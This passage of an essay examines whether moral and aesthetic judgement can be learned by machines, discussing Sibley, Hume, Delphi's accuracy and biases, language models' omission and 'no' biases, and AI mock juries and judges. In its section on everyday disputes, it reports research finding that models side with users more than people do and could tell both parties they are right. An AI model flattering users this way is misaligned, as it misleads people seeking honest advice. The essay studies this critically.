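The philosopher Frank Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, explains in more detail why rules fail here. He asks what a description in plain terms, such as colours, shapes and sizes, can establish about a thing. With most words it can establish a good deal:

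| Word | What a plain description can settle |
|---|---|
| Square | Four equal sides and four right angles always settle it |
| Intelligent | No fixed list exists, but enough good signs settle it, and a sign such as skill at chess never counts against it |
| Contract | Offer and acceptance settle it, unless something such as fraud defeats it |
| Delicate | No description settles it, though some descriptions can rule it out |

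A vase may be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled, yet insipid rather than delicate, since the features we associate with the two qualities are almost the same. A colour that makes one painting delicate can spoil another. Sibley does allow rules for when a quality is absent. If a painting consists only of a few pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background, we can be sure without looking that it is not garish.

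He also observes that a failed imitation of Degas may resemble a successful one more closely than either resembles a successful Fragonard. A system that judges pictures by overall resemblance would then group the failure with the success. A learning system can do better if it is trained to recognise which small differences matter to critics.

Sibley says that a richer vocabulary would not let us state the conditions for applying aesthetic terms such as "delicate". Even samples of every exact shade and line would not help, because a thing's delicacy depends on its particular combination of features. This is a good argument against a checklist, but a weaker one against a model that receives the whole picture, which includes that combination.

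Sibley comes close to describing a scoring model when he imagines a man who has no taste but wants to hide it. The man studies what other people call delicate, works out some generalisations and often says the right thing. Sibley thinks that a slight change in an object could ruin the man's calculations at any time, and that we could easily fool him with a false explanation. Even when he is right, he has guessed that the object is delicate rather than seen that it is. He himself has no more reason to choose tasteful things than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

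How often the man would be wrong is an empirical question, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures may do far better than a man with a notebook. Researchers can test the model by changing one colour in a painting and checking whether its rating changes when the critics' ratings do. A good result would answer Sibley's charge of unreliability, though it would not persuade him that the model has taste. Reliability matters more to someone deciding whether to use the model.

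Sibley's argument is also narrower than it may seem. It concerns whether a work has qualities such as delicacy or balance, which he separates from whether the work is good and whether someone likes it. The LAION scorer predicts how much people would like a picture, so it does not attempt what Sibley considers impossible. He would have better grounds to object if someone presented its score as a judgement of grace or balance.

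Some opinions about art can still be better than others. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) describes two men tasting wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume concludes that some people perceive more than others. He takes the standard of taste to be the shared verdict of "true judges", who have good sense, delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

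Hume's view is compatible with Sibley's, because the standard lies in the judges and not in a list of features. It is encouraging for developers because it suggests a way to choose the examples, but it has two weaknesses. First, nothing like the key in Hume's wine story can confirm a judgement about a painting, so we have to identify the true judges some other way, which is hard to do without already knowing which works are good. Second, Hume admits that good judges will sometimes differ because of temperament or age. A reader may prefer Ovid at 20, Horace at 40 and Tacitus at 50, and Hume sees no point in asking which preference is correct.

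### What people can learn, machines may learn

The strongest reply to the uncodifiability thesis starts from the fact that people learn to make these judgements. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and decides it was right. When she later learns that many more people died as a result, she returns to her original view. Each change in her verdict is a response to a new fact.

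People learn the word "wrong" from a finite number of cases, yet they go on to apply it to new ones and agree with each other much of the time. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be inexplicable if wrong acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up from the facts. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state. They can accept Dancy's claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, because the pattern may consist of many interacting features.

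Philosophers on both sides mostly accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this guarantees only that some true generalisations exist, and these might be enormous lists of possible cases, full of irrelevant detail and with no explanation of why any act is wrong. A child could never learn such a list, so the fact that children do learn to tell right from wrong suggests a pattern simple enough to pick up from limited experience.

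If that is right, the uncodifiability thesis is a poor reason for barring systems that learn. Nobody had to state a theory of ethics to train Delphi, which learned from labelled examples. McDowell himself describes moral teaching in a way that resembles this training. The pupil sees what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and then handles new instances without advice.

McDowell's paper, written two decades earlier, contains a possible answer. He argues that teaching sharpens the pupil's sense of which situations are alike, and that this works because pupil and teacher share a human nature and a way of life. He denies that the pupil works out a hidden formula from the examples, because finding the right one would take a "leap of divination". The things people find funny may have little in common except that people laugh at them, so someone with no sense of humour could study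 a thousand jokes and still misjudge the next one. If cruelty is similar, the pattern exists, but only people who share our reactions can reliably follow it.

A defender of machines can reply that people leave extensive records of their reactions. A large language model has processed far more descriptions of grief, embarrassment and outrage than any child could read, and it may be able to predict those reactions without having them. This seems plausible for ordinary cases, which the records cover well. It is less certain for unusual cases, because the model reaches its answers differently from people, and two methods that agree on ordinary cases may disagree on unusual ones.

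### Right and wrong ways to continue

Any finite set of examples fits more than one pattern. The formulas 2*n* and 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) both give 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *n* = 1 to 4, but for *n* = 5 the first gives 10 and the second gives 34. A fifth example would rule out one of them, but other formulas would fit all five. Every learner therefore needs a tendency to prefer some patterns over others. In people, this tendency seems to come from human nature and upbringing, and in a model it comes from design and training.

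Developers usually test a model on labelled cases kept out of its training, which is a sensible way to check whether it has learned the pattern in the raters' labels. The test works less well for questions unlike those in the collection, and it can't reveal a mistake that the raters share. In a slave-owning society where 99% of raters thought it acceptable to sell a person, a model that agreed would do very well on the test, and one that condemned slavery would appear broken.

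Sparks warns that machines which predict people's moral judgements could make the views of imperfect people at one time and place harder to change. Retraining the machines would help only after enough people had changed their minds, and people might be slower to do so if they relied on the machines for advice.

Human learners face this difficulty too. The first people to oppose slavery applied familiar ideas about cruelty to people whom their neighbours ignored. To those neighbours, this may have looked as arbitrary as writing 1004 after 1000 when adding two each time. Nobody could have distinguished the reformers from cranks by counting opinions.

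McDowell says that in hard cases people often end up asking "don't you see?" but can still offer comparisons and general considerations that fall short of proof. He rejects the idea that a question has a right answer only if a formula can settle it. If he is right, the lack of a rule doesn't excuse a machine's bad verdict, and we should judge the machine partly by the considerations it offers. But a persuasive system can also offer good-sounding considerations for a bad answer.

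The choice of raters matters just as much. Suppose 90 casual viewers rate a painting 8 out of 10, while 10 experienced critics rate it 3. The average is 7.5, so a model trained on it learns mostly what casual viewers like. Hume would use the critics' scores. That may be reasonable for a museum, but a company choosing pictures for a calendar has more reason to care about casual viewers.

Choosing a panel is harder for moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that particularism explains why we might distrust the idea of a moral expert. If there is no body of moral principles, nobody can qualify by mastering it. A developer who selects the raters is therefore taking a position in ethics, and the uncertainty Cox describes about which moral view to act on becomes uncertainty about whose judgements to copy.

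### Judges who are each consistent but disagree

Even an ideal panel would leave the problem of how to combine its members' judgements. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and only then. Suppose three judges reach these conclusions:

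| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge's views are consistent, but a majority thinks there was a valid contract, a majority thinks the defendant broke it, and a majority thinks he isn't liable. He wins if the court counts votes on liability, but loses if it counts votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them.

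A court that always decided by the premises would avoid the contradiction, but it could reach a verdict that all its members reject. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each supports this only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so every claim has a two-to-one majority. A decision based on the premises would therefore take away the pay rise, although all three oppose giving it up.

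A cleverer voting method might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit prove that no method can meet all of three conditions and always produce a rational set of group judgements. The conditions are:

- **Universal domain:** the method accepts any combination of judgements, as long as each person's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

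"Rational" here means complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the propositions it accepts). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negation of that conjunction.

The three judges show how the proof works. Two of them accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "he broke it", and two accept "these are not both true". Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the method must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept that both premises are true, and therefore that there was a valid contract, which it has rejected.

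If an even number of people split equally over the conjunction, the method must treat the conjunction and its negation alike, so it accepts both or neither.

Real groups manage by giving up at least one of the conditions. The simplest way is to let one person decide, which violates anonymity. Deciding by the premises violates systematicity and requires someone to choose which propositions count as premises. A group can also require more than a simple majority, but then it may fail to reach a judgement. With three propositions, List and Pettit's threshold is support from more than two thirds of the members. Fewer than a third then reject any one accepted proposition, so at least one member must accept all the accepted propositions. Since that member is consistent, those propositions can't contradict each other. In the contract case no proposition meets the threshold, so the court can't decide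 anything.

The remaining possibility is for members' views to converge. Majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose own views are consistent. The three judges cannot be lined up this way.

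The theorem concerns ways of combining judgements and applies to three human judges as much as to three chatbots on a mock jury, so it does not show that machines are worse judges than people. A single model can still have a consistent set of views, as each of the three judges does. But a developer cannot defend a model's verdict simply by saying that it follows what most people think, because the majority view may contradict itself.

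A training set can contain this contradiction without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer asks the raters each question separately and keeps only the majority answers. In the contract case, the labels would be that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that he is not liable. Anyone who sees only these labels may take the last one for a mistake, although every rater was consistent. The developer could reveal the problem by keeping each rater's full set of answers, but that would not solve it.

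A model could partly avoid this problem by reporting probabilities, because List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements. It could give the share of judges who accept each proposition, which is two thirds for each premise and one third for liability. These figures are consistent with each other, and they show how much the judges disagree, which a verdict does not. But a court has to say whether the defendant is liable, and if it counts any share above one half as a yes, it gets the same three incompatible answers as before.

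Human panels have an advantage over most training sets because their members can talk to each other. Judge 2 might persuade Judge 3 that the defendant kept to the terms. A majority would then hold, consistently, that the contract was valid, that he did not break it and that he is not liable. List and Pettit mention some doubt that discussion reliably brings people's views closer together. But raters who label cases alone cannot persuade each other, and the developer must decide, openly or not, which of their judgements to override.

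## How moral-judgement systems perform and fail

Delphi is the best-known attempt to build a moral judge from cases that people labelled individually. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put it online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. It is old and small by 2026 standards, but researchers have since found some of its faults, in other forms, in general language models.

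### What Delphi learned and how people marked it

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1.5 million of Delphi's 1.7 million judgements come from Social Chemistry, a collection of rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations. According to *A Word on Machine Ethics*, much of this material goes back to a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

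The researchers used software to multiply the examples. It generated "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" from "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", and Delphi learned to disagree with the new statement and agree with the original. Other steps attached an act to different circumstances or turned a statement into a question. There were therefore fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements.

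A user can query Delphi in three ways. She can describe an act, such as driving a friend to the airport without bringing a licence, and get a rating of good, discretionary or bad with a short phrase such as "it is irresponsible". She can enter a statement, such as "women cannot be scientists", and get agreement or disagreement. Or she can enter two acts and ask which is morally better.

Delphi's reported accuracy of 92.8% is the share of its answers that crowdworkers judged plausible. Three crowdworkers rated each of its answers to 1,000 test questions it had not seen, and the majority decided. "Plausible" is a weaker standard than "right". A reader might accept either "it's rude" or "it's okay" as an answer about ignoring a friend's call on a bus. A separate automatic score was also lenient, because it treated "good" and "discretionary" as the same class.

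GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, scored 60.2% on the same test without worked examples in its prompt and 82.8% with a few. Jiang and colleagues took the lower score as evidence that developers must teach machines morality explicitly, but the higher score weakens that inference. A few examples can't teach much morality, so they probably showed GPT-3 what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on 0.1% of its examples, which suggests that its underlying model already had most of what the test required.

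Delphi did better on 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test whether it responded to context. When they added a detail to a simple act, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, so it had clearly learned more than a list of good and bad verbs. It matched the size of the change in only 74.5% of cases.

### Verdicts that turn on a phrase

Delphi makes some mistakes that hardly any person would make. In an example from the 2025 paper, it classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, the label for acts that are up to the individual, but classed the same crime as negative when it was worded "mass genocide in the name of the greater good".

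Delphi also handled large numbers badly. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports Delphi's verdicts on spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi labelled $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. People disagree about how much is too much, but few would set the limit above $15 million.

Other odd pairs of judgements are harder to call errors. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi labelled "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable. One could defend the difference because a cyborg is still partly human. But Delphi gives no reasons, so a user can't tell whether its labels reflect that distinction or just an unfamiliar word.

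The researchers tested Delphi more systematically with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every answer that disagreed with a statement as a sign of bias. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, about 105. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

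This change of wording makes some difference to the meaning, because poor people in some places lack rights that they should have. A model that learned from descriptions of the world might label the first statement false and the second fair. A sociologist could reasonably make that distinction, but a user who wanted to know whether homeless people have rights could easily read the answer as a moral verdict.

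Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral views. They had to change the wording because Delphi agreed with every statement in one questionnaire and rejected almost all the direct negations. Milder opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", better revealed which verdicts would hold.

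Delphi ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, as American liberals tend to do. It agreed with every item about giving equal weight to everyone's welfare and with none that allowed harm for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues conclude that it mostly reflects the moral views of the groups its annotators came from. They also found that its answers depended on whether a question described doing something, such as sacrificing one's leg to save another person's life, or choosing not to do it. Delphi gave more definite answers to questions about acting and usually returned a neutral label for questions about refraining.

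### The critics and the reply

*A Word on Machine Ethics* argues that Delphi would still have been flawed even if it had been more accurate. A later version of the paper appeared as *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022).

The first objection to Delphi is that many of its judgements are not moral ones. It labelled drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice. Asked about drinking coffee as a Mormon, it answered "you shouldn't", which reports a religious rule. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what the speaker wants, what would serve the speaker's goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question.

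Short descriptions also leave out most of what a person would notice. The critics cite an experiment in which people chose differently in a moral dilemma when they acted it out in virtual reality than when they read it. The experiment shows that the form of a question affects people's choices, but it doesn't show which form leads to better judgement. A person in virtual reality may see something that the text omitted, or may panic.

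Delphi's critics object that it sets norms as well as describing opinion. They extend this objection to the way it combines judgements, because an average often reflects the majority's view. They contrast this with a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Those guesses could be checked against the ox's actual weight, but moral questions lack such a ground truth. In parts of Europe, an average of moral opinions would include widespread prejudice against Roma people.

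They add that nobody is accountable for the result. A crowdworker can defend the judgement she gave, but she can't control how a model later uses it, and no individual holds the blended view the model produces. They would prefer AI to be like a seat belt, which protects people without understanding ethics. That comparison suits a car better than a chatbot whose users ask whether they were wrong to miss a funeral. The chatbot's developers have to choose how it responds, and even a refusal reflects a view about what such a system should do.

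Delphi's developers have answered parts of this critique and conceded others. They say they included social conventions on purpose, because recent work in psychology finds no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. This is a fair defence of the verdict on talking loudly in a library, but it does little to defend the one on soy milk, where no convention is broken.

Delphi's developers now say that it predicts the judgements of American participants, most of them educated and white. It labels eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where many people consider it unclean. The developers also say that they released the judgements without necessarily endorsing them, and that Delphi is "not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday ethical decisions. The website carried a similar warning within days of its launch. A warning may stop some people from relying on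 a verdict, but it doesn't change the verdict's form.

Their main reply is to combine learning from opinion with rules that can correct it. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements, and later argued that principles of justice should also guide the result. The hybrid version of Delphi works roughly as follows:

1. One program rephrases the act in several ways and another splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" gives "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
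2. Delphi judges each version and each part.
3. Ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", add verdicts of their own.
4. The system marks every pair of verdicts that conflict, then looks for the overall judgement that resolves the conflicts best.

In the genocide example, the other labels outweigh the stray neutral one, so the system returns a negative verdict. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of deliberately provocative questions and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Users can also see which rule or part of the act led to the result, which partly meets critics' demand for transparency.

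But the hybrid gives up part of an advantage the researchers had claimed for learning from examples, which was that it reduces the influence of their own values because the judgements come from people at large. By adding ten rules to correct those judgements, the researchers are choosing a moral theory again. Most of us would welcome a rule against genocide, but it is less obvious who should choose the rule about, say, breaking the law to feed a hungry child.

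### Models that prefer "no"

People have since turned to general chatbots for moral advice, a use that Delphi's developers disclaimed. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested how a range of language models made decisions or advised people in realistic moral dilemmas.

The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* describes two studies. The first put 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In those that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than the participants, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The second study, with 490 participants, found omission bias again.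 It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias people did not share, so rewording a question could change a model's decision even when the physical act stayed the same.

The two biases are easy to confuse, because answering "no" to "Should she act?" also favours doing nothing. Asking the question both ways separates them, as three invented models show:

| Model | Answers yes to "Should she act?" | Answers yes to "Should she hold back?" | Favours acting, under each wording |
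|---|---|---|---|
| A: prefers "no" | 30% | 30% | 30%, then 70% |
| B: prefers inaction | 30% | 70% | 30%, then 30% |
| C: prefers both | 10% | 50% | 10%, then 50% |

Model A has no preference for inaction, since it favours acting half the time on average, but it often contradicts itself. It answers yes to the first question in 30% of dilemmas and yes to the second in at most another 30%, so in at least 40% it answers no to both, advising against both acting and holding back.

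For a judge, a bias towards answering "no" is a more serious fault than a bias towards inaction. The models' preference for inaction is stronger than the average American's and may be mistaken, but it can be defended as a moral view, because many people believe that it is worse to kill than to let die. There is no such defence for giving a different answer to the same question because it is worded differently. If a court asked Model A whether to convict a defendant, the model would lean towards acquittal, and if asked whether to acquit him, it would lean towards conviction.

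A user can reduce the problem by asking the question both ways and ignoring the model whenever its answers conflict. With Model A, this would leave at least 40% of dilemmas without advice, and the remaining answers could still be wrong. The check would not detect Model B's lean.

Newer models have reduced some of these faults. On Delphi's test, without examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 60.2% for GPT-3 to 79.4% for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored only 79.5%. GPT-4o was the exception to the preference for "no", so a general language model can avoid that fault. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the patterns Cheung and colleagues found appeared across models, ways of prompting and types of dilemma. These comparisons do not include the leading models of 2026, which would have to be tested on more than one wording to find out whether they do better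 or worse.

### What the tests leave out

*Robustness of large language models* reports that previous conclusions about the models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld", and recommends sounder methods for future studies. If a model's answer depends on the prompt, a study that uses only one prompt may have measured the effect of that prompt rather than the model's moral judgement. This problem affects favourable findings as much as unfavourable ones.

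*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), which tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, reports "context-sensitive patterns beyond utilitarian bias". A good judge should respond to context, since it matters whether a broken promise saved a life. Researchers should therefore test models with changes that should alter the verdict, such as a new fact, as well as changes that should not, such as a synonym. If they used only the second kind, a model that never changed its answer would pass.

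Everyday disputes are also hard to judge because the person asking usually tells the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that leading models endorse their users' actions more often than people do. Some of this may be reasonable, since any listener might side with a man who says his neighbour shouted at him but leaves out that he had just cut down the neighbour's tree. The model is at fault when it fails to ask what the neighbour would say, or is too sure without knowing.

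Having each party tell the story in turn would expose a model's tendency to side with whoever is speaking. If a model sides with the speaker in 70% of tellings, it must tell both parties they are right in at least 40% of disputes (0.7 + 0.7 − 1). Each would then believe that a neutral adviser had backed him. The strangers who judged the Reddit posts behind much of Delphi's training data also had only one side's account to go on.

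Most evaluations make the task even easier by pointing out what matters. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (Flynn, 2026) summarises a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers on the ethics of language models. The vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. In ordinary life, nobody points these features out. For example, a manager may ask a chatbot to shorten a reference letter that mentions a harassment complaint in its third paragraph. A model could do very well on trolley problems and still cut that paragraph without comment.

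Agreement with people is also a poor test where people are biased. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that humans and language models both tend to blame driverless cars, and suggest that models may pick up such judgements from human-written training text.

### Advice that readers admire

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues nevertheless found that people rated a language model's moral advice above that of a professional ethicist, a demanding standard of comparison. The result is evidence against the claim that machines can only produce crude or heartless advice. Moral advice that people find thoughtful may also help them see a problem from another side.

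It does not show that the advice was correct. Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the study on omission bias, warned in PsyPost that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling". Their preference for "no" shows how much a convincing answer can differ from a correct one. A model may recommend opposite courses of action when the same question is worded in two ways, and defend each in an elegant paragraph. As with the opinions in Volokh's persuasion test, a reader who sees only one paragraph can't tell that the other might have persuaded her too.

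Readers also tend to prefer verdicts they already agree with. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI's moral verdicts depended on whether the verdict matched their own belief and on what they thought of AI in general. The study concludes that this makes AI a doubtful mediator in morally complex situations. Each person in a dispute may call the AI wise or biased depending on whether it agrees with them. A developer who trained a model to get higher ratings for its verdicts would be rewarding it, at least in part, for agreeing with the raters.

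Human ethicists also win approval through good prose and agreeable conclusions. A newspaper columnist's popularity doesn't prove that her advice is right any more than a chatbot's does. But she publishes under her own name, so readers can compare her columns from different years. A chatbot's answers mostly stay in private conversations, which makes its contradictions harder to notice.

### Whom people want to decide

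People who admire a machine's advice may still not want it to decide. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people generally resist AI in moral decisions because they think morality requires a human mind capable of understanding and compassion. People can judge advice by its quality, but when they consider who should have authority over them, they also want someone they can question and hold responsible for mistakes.

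*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI, with each person rating 12 of them. Participants marked whether each one was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons got the lowest average rating, 1.31. People thought that justifying personal decisions by citing an AI's advice reduced accountability more than anything else on the list, and a judge who blamed software for her sentence would be doing something similar.

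The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between the items. For uses by organisations, the researchers' formula is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality's score is the share of people who ticked it. If 80% of people considered an imaginary sentencing program risky, 40% beneficial, 10% dishonest, 50% unnatural and 60% likely to reduce accountability, its predicted rating would be about 2.9, well below the neutral 4. If the court then made a named judge answer for every sentence, and only 10% still thought the program likely to reduce accountability, the predicted rating would rise to about 3.4. On these made-up figures, making a human responsible would make the program more acceptable, but its rating would stay below neutral.

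The formula describes a pattern in people's answers, so changing one perception might not change the rating by that amount. Attitudes may also shift, since participants with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting (a correlation of 0.22). Whether people accept a machine's judgements also doesn't show how accurate those judgements are.

In five studies, Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants rated AI more favourably than humans in one moral role, upholding rules that someone else had made. A clothing company, for instance, might use AI to check whether suppliers obey a ban on child labour. Participants thought AI was less likely than a person to have ulterior motives, such as protecting a profitable supplier.

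This preference fits the complaint that human judges are inconsistent or self-interested, and it may be sensible where the rule is clear and the records are good. But the company that owns the software can still be self-interested. It could choose which suppliers to check, or set the threshold for a violation so high that few would fail. Upholding a rule also takes more judgement than the participants may have assumed. Even the programmers who automated a speed limit had to decide what counted as one offence, and anyone enforcing a ban on child labour has to decide whether a 15-year-old who helps in her parents' workshop after school is a worker.

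## How AI judges and jurors compare with people

Courts have to decide how far a rule extends and whether to enforce it in a hard case. Researchers can study how AI systems do this by giving them cases that people have also decided. In several of these experiments, language models followed the legal rule more strictly than human judges did, and legal scholars disagree about whether that makes the models better or worse judges.

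### Three chatbots on a jury

The mock robbery trial held at the University of North Carolina on 24 October 2025 is the loosest of these comparisons. Joseph Kennedy based it on a juvenile case he had defended through the law school's clinic. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, is a 17-year-old Black student at a school where 10% of the students are Black. A white 15-year-old testified that Justus stood behind him with a "menacing" stare while another Black student demanded money. UNC School of Law reports that law students argued both sides live while the organisers fed the testimony to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as text.

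The chatbots then deliberated over several rounds. According to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty*, ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, partly because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude favoured acquittal, and Grok was "torn". After discussion ChatGPT changed its position, and all three acquitted.

In the real case, a judge sitting without a jury quickly convicted the defendant, and the North Carolina Court of Appeals affirmed the conviction. That verdict is hard to compare with the chatbots' acquittal because the chatbots didn't hear the real witnesses and the judge didn't hear the students' arguments. No human jury heard the mock trial, so nobody knows whether one would have acquitted too. The appeal ruling is limited evidence that the judge was right, because appeal courts usually ask only whether the evidence could support a conviction.

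The trial also took place only once. Even if the three chatbots would convict in nine runs out of ten, a single trial could still end in acquittal. Kennedy could rerun the deliberation a hundred times from the same transcript at little cost to see how often ChatGPT persuades the other two instead.

The trial shows that general chatbots can follow a case from a transcript, apply instructions about the burden of proof and change position in response to an argument. It also shows that formalism can help a defendant, since these jurors insisted on proof of shared intent, as the law requires, and acquitted someone whom a human judge had convicted.

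Members of the panel that discussed the verdict had deeper objections. Eisha Jain, a law professor, called the idea "absolutely dystopian". She thinks jurors bring life experience that AI cannot replicate, and she values their power of nullification. She also doubts a machine would ever ask why the case was a criminal matter at all. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen argued that a system must represent the world to apply a standard like reasonable doubt, and it is far from clear that a model that predicts the next word does so.

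*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) studies simulated jurors more systematically. It introduces JuryBench, a collection of controversial criminal cases in which researchers can vary the jurors' profiles and the defendant's background and emotional statement. The statement could help or hurt the defendant. The simulated jurors tended to keep their early impressions, and ideology or affinity influenced their decisions.

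Psychologists have found similar patterns in human jurors. If early impressions usually persist in models too, ChatGPT's change of position may have been unusual. But the researchers gave the models juror profiles to play, so some of the ideological voting may only reflect those roles. The simulation also leaves out full cross-examination and the defendant's body language, which could matter a lot when he expresses remorse.

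### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

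This two-by-two design separates the effect of precedent from the effect of sympathy. If a group upholds the lower court in 80% of the versions where precedent supports it and in 40% of those where precedent opposes it, precedent makes a difference of 40 percentage points. The researchers can calculate the effect of sympathy from the same decisions by comparing the two versions with a sympathetic defendant to the two without.

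Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was the opposite of the pattern among the judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students at elite American law schools had also followed the law and ignored sympathy, so GPT-4o decided much as a law student would.

The judges' results surprised law professors, who had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics, according to *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, which describes the original experiment. But the precedent was weak, and each judge saw only one version of the case. With about 15 judges on each side of the comparison, a difference of up to roughly 35 percentage points could easily have been chance. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect of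 precedent on these judges, but not a moderate one.

Other research makes the finding harder to dismiss. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed the few experiments that directly test whether the law affects judges' decisions and found the effect "puzzlingly weak".

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, but neither approach worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the chatbot Claude wrote and the researchers lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

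### A question with a right answer

In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, the two researchers gave OpenAI's newer model GPT-5 a choice-of-law problem, in which a court has to decide which state's law applies to a dispute involving more than one state. This question is more technical than whether a war criminal's conviction should stand, and here the researchers could mark each decision as right or wrong.

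The human results came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. In the case, the judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Wyoming follows an old rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota follows a modern standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in a case like this would normally be the state where both parties live.

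| Court | Accident | Parties' home | Law the court should apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

The researchers also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, which gave eight versions in all.

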